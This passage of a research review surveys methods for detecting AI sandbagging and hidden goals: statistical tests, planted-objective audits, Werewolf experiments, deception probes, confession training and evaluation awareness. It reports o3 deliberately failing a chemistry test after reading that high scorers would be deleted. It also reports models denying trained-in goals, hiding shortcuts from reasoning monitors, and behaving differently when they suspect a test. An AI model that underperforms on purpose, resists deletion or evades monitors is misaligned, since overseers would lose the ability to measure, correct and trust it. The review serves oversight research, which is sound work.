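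While a sandbagger uses its favourite action, each score is very informative. The sandbagger then has a 75% chance of scoring 90, compared with 1% for an incapable agent, so a score of 90 favours sandbagging by 75 to 1. A score of 0 favours incapacity by 95 to 1. But once the sandbagger switches to the safest action, it behaves exactly like an incapable agent, so further scores add no evidence.

This explains why the test works badly when the limit is strict. In simulations with a limit of 500, it separated sandbagging from incapacity almost perfectly, regardless of how long the unsupervised period lasted. With a limit of 100 and 100 unsupervised steps, it was almost useless. Dyer and colleagues therefore suggest keeping agents unaware of how strict the limit is and how long they will be unsupervised afterwards.

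The test also depends on some strong assumptions:

- The agent knows the limit and the length of the unsupervised period, and it calculates the best strategy exactly.
- The overseer knows what the agent believes about both, and how likely each action is to produce each score.
- An incapable agent always chooses the safest action.

An honest agent of moderate ability fits neither explanation, but the ratio will still favour one of them. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also foresee the test and depart from the optimal strategy. They tried the method only on simulated agents, so their results are better evidence about when sandbagging would benefit an agent than about how often an overseer could detect it.

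### What models told to underperform can show

Researchers had told the models to underperform or to be more cautious in the tests that produced Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' detection rates, all of Cacioli's results and the below-chance scores of Claude and Gemini. These results therefore reflect how each model interprets an instruction. Llama treated "underperform" roughly as "answer E or F", and small changes in wording took Qwen from ignoring the request to avoiding nearly every right answer.

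A model with its own reason to hide ability might behave differently from one that is merely obeying an instruction, because only the first has a reason to choose errors that look natural. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank report, describes a 2025 test by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

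These experiments are limited mostly in how well they measure the tests' power to catch real sandbagging. False-positive rates come from ordinary models, so they do not depend on why a sandbagger underperforms. The argument about below-chance scores also holds for any motive, because a model cannot avoid right answers that reliably without information about them. But a detection rate of 94% for obedient models is weak evidence of the rate for strategic ones, and Regan's calibration checks have the same limitation.

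Models trained to sandbag are a harder test for detection methods than models that are only told to. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that detection based on outputs alone is not robust to models trained to look genuinely weak.

Researchers can also test whether a model underperforms without being asked to. *Propensities Please* describes a test in which a model answers ordinary data-analysis questions, then gets the ones it answered correctly again, this time labelled as a test for dangerous abilities. Its earlier answers show that it can succeed. The comparison still needs a second run without the label. If a model gets each of these questions right 80% of the time, its score on the ones it first got right will fall from 100% to about 80% on a second attempt, even if it is trying just as hard.

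## Tests for AI systems that pursue an undisclosed goal

Unlike sandbagging, an undisclosed goal does not have to lower any test score. Researchers also have few real cases where they know for certain what goal a system was pursuing. They therefore plant a goal in a model, through training or secret instructions, and measure how often a detection method finds it.

### Anthropic's audit of a planted objective

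In 2025 Anthropic trained a model using an exploitable reward model, a program that scores answers during training (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025, *Spilling the Beans*). The trained model's hidden objective was to give answers it predicted such programs would rate highly, even when those answers were worse for the user.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, and it failed, as FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) points out. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result does not show which mattered more.

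FAR.AI, a research organisation, planted a simpler goal in a model, which always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions and denies having the goal unless the questioner gives a password. FAR.AI uses this model to argue that outputs may contain no evidence of a secret goal. The physics answers do contain evidence, though the denials may not. If 1% of honest physics answers contain the word, the chance that five in a row all contain it is 1 in 10 billion. Even if an overseer checked 50,000 equally rare words in each of 100 subjects, the chance of finding such a run by luck would be at most 1 in 2,000.

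Counting works here because the goal affects every physics answer. The hypothetical purchasing agent that chose supplier A 55% of the time would be much harder to detect, because its preference changed only about one order in twenty.

### One Werewolf player with a different objective

Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, planted objectives in AI players of the party game Werewolf. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate someone each night. The other six are villagers, who try to identify the werewolves. Every day, all surviving players debate and then vote in secret on whom to expel. One villager, the Seer, learns a player's role each night. Another, the Doctor, protects one player from elimination.

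The researchers changed one player's objective, but not its role, to either survival alone or its own team's defeat. They tested four language models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

The researchers then converted the players' text into numerical representations of its meaning. Private reasoning fell into distinct groups by objective, although werewolves who wanted only to survive were hard to tell from ordinary ones. Public messages from players with different objectives overlapped heavily. Twice a day, the researchers asked the other players whether anyone had a true objective that did not fit their role. More than 90% of the time, they said no.

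The difference in private reasoning is less surprising given that the researchers had put the objective in the player's instructions, and the reasoning often repeated it. One villager, for example, began by writing that its sole objective was survival. A model that had acquired a goal in training might never state it in its reasoning.

The public messages also provided some evidence. An ordinary Seer revealed its role or its findings in 53% of its messages, compared with 37% for a Seer whose only goal was to survive. If messages were independent, an overseer would need about 150 messages from each kind of Seer for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A day's debate has only eight speaking turns, shared by all the players, so she would need many games.

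Private actions gave a clearer signal. The next table gives the percentage of nights on which the Doctor protected itself.

| Doctor's objective | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its team wins | 5.7% | 15.3% | 9.1% | 13.6% |
| It survives | 38.0% | 70.3% | 23.7% | 33.3% |
| Its team loses | 17.1% | 59.7% | 16.2% | 21.0% |

If each night's choice is independent, a Qwen Doctor whose only goal is to survive is about 29 times as likely as an ordinary one to protect itself on two nights out of three. To use this evidence, an overseer has to see the Doctor's private choices and think of counting how often it protects itself. She also needs honest games by the same model for comparison, because Gemma's ordinary Doctor protected itself almost as often as GPT-5 mini's sabotaging one.

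Game results were a weaker signal of a hidden goal than players' actions. The village team won 71% of ordinary games, and having one member who cared only about survival lowered this by an average of 14 percentage points. Reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 190 games of each kind. With 30 of each, most of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant.

### Covert persuasion and the need for a control group

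A chatbot with a covert political aim makes no move that an overseer can easily count, because its effect is on what users believe. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured such an effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- One group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- Another used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up.
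- The last group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Comparing users' opinions before and after the eight weeks could not reliably reveal a one-point change, because opinions also change for other reasons. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one later, which looks exactly like successful persuasion. The covert chatbot also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, so average support for the policy might not have changed. The group with the ordinary chatbot experiences the same outside events and the same drift towards moderation, so comparing the two groups isolates the covert chatbot's effect.

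Even with a control group, the covert effect is hard to measure. A simple comparison of final opinions would need about 13,600 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with about 120 for the open effect. Velez and colleagues had roughly 1,050 per group if the groups were equal in size. Accounting for each person's earlier opinion makes the comparison more precise, but the one-point estimate is still uncertain.

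A small effect can matter when a chatbot has many users. Among ten million people, a shift of one percentage point means that 100,000 would answer differently. To detect such an effect in a deployed chatbot, its overseer would need to give the control group a version without the undisclosed aim. If she suspected every current copy, she could randomly assign some users to an older model, but the two models might differ in persuasiveness for reasons unrelated to the aim.

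### Probes that read a model's internal state

Researchers have also tried to detect hidden goals with probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 163,016 conversations for training probes to recognise when a model says something it believes is false. Half the conversations contain such a statement, which usually contradicts a fact established earlier.

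The researchers then tested the probes on eight versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each version whether it had a particular goal, sometimes naming its real goal, so the denial was a lie, and sometimes naming a goal it did not have. They removed the written reasoning before testing the probes.

In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and only one of them was lying. A reader could not have told which one from the denials alone, but the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

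For each of the eight models, Hollinsworth and colleagues report the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest denial. Guessing would give 50%. The probability was between 90% and 99.7% for five models, 81% and 83% for two others, and only 63% for one trained to sandbag in mathematics.

A much simpler method did about as well, with a median score of 91.3% compared with 90.8% for the probe. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it assigned to the admission and the denial, regardless of which answer it would give. This method needs access to the model's output probabilities but no probe.

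#### A goal that depends on the customer

One of the eight models steered business customers towards renting computer chips from a fictional company, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with free users. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe detected 94% of the model's false denials in conversations with business customers but only 2% in conversations with free users, no better than flagging denials at random.

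An auditor who used a free account would therefore have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that, with free users, the model does not "believe" it has the goal. If so, its denial is sincere, and a lie detector that does not flag it is working correctly. But the model will still favour Bird Labs with business customers.

They give a similar explanation for the mathematics sandbagger. The score rose from 63% to 93% once the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour. This is reasonable evidence that the model had not recognised its own goal. Without such a check, a researcher could explain away any missed detection by saying the model did not believe it was lying.

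#### False alarms

If 1 in 100 models had a hidden goal, and the probe caught 94% of those models with a false-alarm rate of 2%, only about a third of the flagged models would have a hidden goal. The overseer also has to guess which goal to ask about. If she asked an honest model about 100 possible goals, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87%.

The same problem arises when probes monitor an agent's work step by step. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave some agents a secret side task and set each detector to flag 1% of honest steps. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught more of the steps taken after the side task began than another AI model that read the agent's actions did, by 25 to 28 percentage points. But at that setting, an honest job of 100 steps would raise one false alarm on average. An overseer would need to combine evidence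 over many steps, as chess officials do with moves.

### Training a model to report its objective

An overseer doesn't have to guess a model's goal if the model discloses it. Li and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and used each twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In each of the 770 examples, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. None of the examples contained a hidden objective.

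The researchers then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a secret objective and an instruction to keep it confidential. In one, the user asked it to book flights for visitors, but its secret instructions were to book only American Airlines, whose flights were far more expensive. This closely resembles the example of an agent that favours supplier A.

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret objective. After the training, its F1 score was 0.98 out of 1. F1 combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of alarms that are correct. The trained model falsely claimed to have a secret objective in 0–1% of interrogations, but these covered only 80 honest runs, so the rate on new tasks could be higher.

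After the training, the model also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task, compared with none before. When the researchers gave it an innocent cover story to tell, it revealed the same amount in three of the four tasks.

Confessing did not make the model behave better, as it still completed its hidden objectives about as often as before. It also confessed whether or not it had succeeded. A confession was therefore evidence of its instructions, but an overseer would still have to check the bookings to find out what it had done.

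Part of the effect may arise because the trained model is less obedient to system instructions. When these conflicted with a user's request, the model followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. The secrecy instruction was also a system instruction, so a less obedient model would break it more often. Li and colleagues think this probably contributed but was not the main cause.

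The more serious limitation is that the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it could still read. It might be unable to describe a goal acquired in training, as the mathematics sandbagger may have been. The experiments with probes are more realistic in this respect, because the researchers had trained the goals into the models.

### Why labels for deception are hard to trust

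In Smerdon's chess experiment, the researchers supplied the engine moves, so they knew which players had received help. Labelling a model's statement as deceptive is harder because the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. Without those examples, they cannot measure how often a detector is right about the cases that matter most, in which a model deliberately creates a false belief to achieve a goal.

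Some apparent deception may be closer to a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Likewise, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be responding to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe something false.

Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House, and the president asks about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. The test's scoring rules would count this as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

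Instructions can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. If Gemini had come to believe this, it was not lying when it said it was Qwen.

Planting a goal helps, but researchers still have to check that the training produced the intended belief. They can't rely on asking the model if they have also trained it to deny the goal. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways, so that researchers can confirm the beliefs without the model admitting to them.

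*Telling FIBS* deals with part of this criticism by looking for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its motive. But its tests of hidden goals kept only lies that a monitor had identified from the model's private reasoning, and honest denials that the monitor had not flagged. The probe did not see that reasoning, but its detection rates still apply only to lies the model revealed there. Smith and colleagues had warned about such labels, because a detector that works on deception a model writes down may fail when the model leaves its deception unwritten.

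This argument is much less damaging to tests based on actions. Researchers can see from the booking whether an agent chose a more expensive flight, and they can establish that a secret instruction caused the choice by removing the instruction and running the task again. They can then measure how often a test finds that effect without deciding whether the model intended to deceive. An overseer who wants to protect the travel budget may not need to know the model's intent.

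### When training hides the reasoning

Private reasoning gave the clearest signal in the Werewolf games, but training can make it less informative. For example, if a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning too, the model could learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which training accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which is one reason they prefer probes.

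Before the penalty, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards, it takes 80 and mentions 40. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut would miss 10 before the penalty and 40 after it. A developer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would think the training had removed more than half of the shortcuts, when it had removed a fifth.

Such a result would not show that the model planned to hide anything, because penalising a kind of sentence in training makes the model write it less often, whether or not its behaviour changes.

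Models also need written reasoning less than they used to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing down their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous limit of about six minutes. Solving a mathematics problem is different from pursuing a secret goal, but the result weakens the assumption that a model must write down a complicated plan before carrying it out.

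### Models that suspect a test

Even a complete record of a model's behaviour may be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and an honest model might do so and carry on as usual. But suppose a model pursues a hidden goal only when it does not suspect a test, and then only 5% of the time. In 1,000 test cases, it would suspect a test in 960 and pursue the goal in about two of the other 40, an overall rate of 0.2%. If it suspected nothing in real use, the rate would be 5%, or 25 times as high.

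The overseer could examine those 40 cases separately, but there is a 13% chance that none of them would show the behaviour. She also can't be sure that the model was unsuspecting in all of them, since it may have had suspicions that it didn't write down.

Artificial tests are often easy to recognise. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions written for honesty tests and asked for the author's most likely job. It often answered "AI safety researcher" or "machine-learning engineer", which it rarely did for instructions from real users. The question may itself have drawn the model's attention to who wrote the instructions, so the experiment does not show how often it would recognise a test without being asked.

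Behaviour under test can still be a useful baseline if the model behaves honestly there and differently elsewhere. In the Go case, the league compared Metta's online moves with his moves in person, where cheating would have been harder. An overseer could compare an agent's choices in tests with its choices in real work. But an honest agent may be more careful when it suspects a test, and an agent with a subtle preference may follow it in both settings, leaving no difference to find.

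She could make the comparison fairer by using old orders from the company's records as tests and mixing them with new ones. The agent would have less reason to treat the tests differently, and she would already know how the suppliers had performed on those orders.
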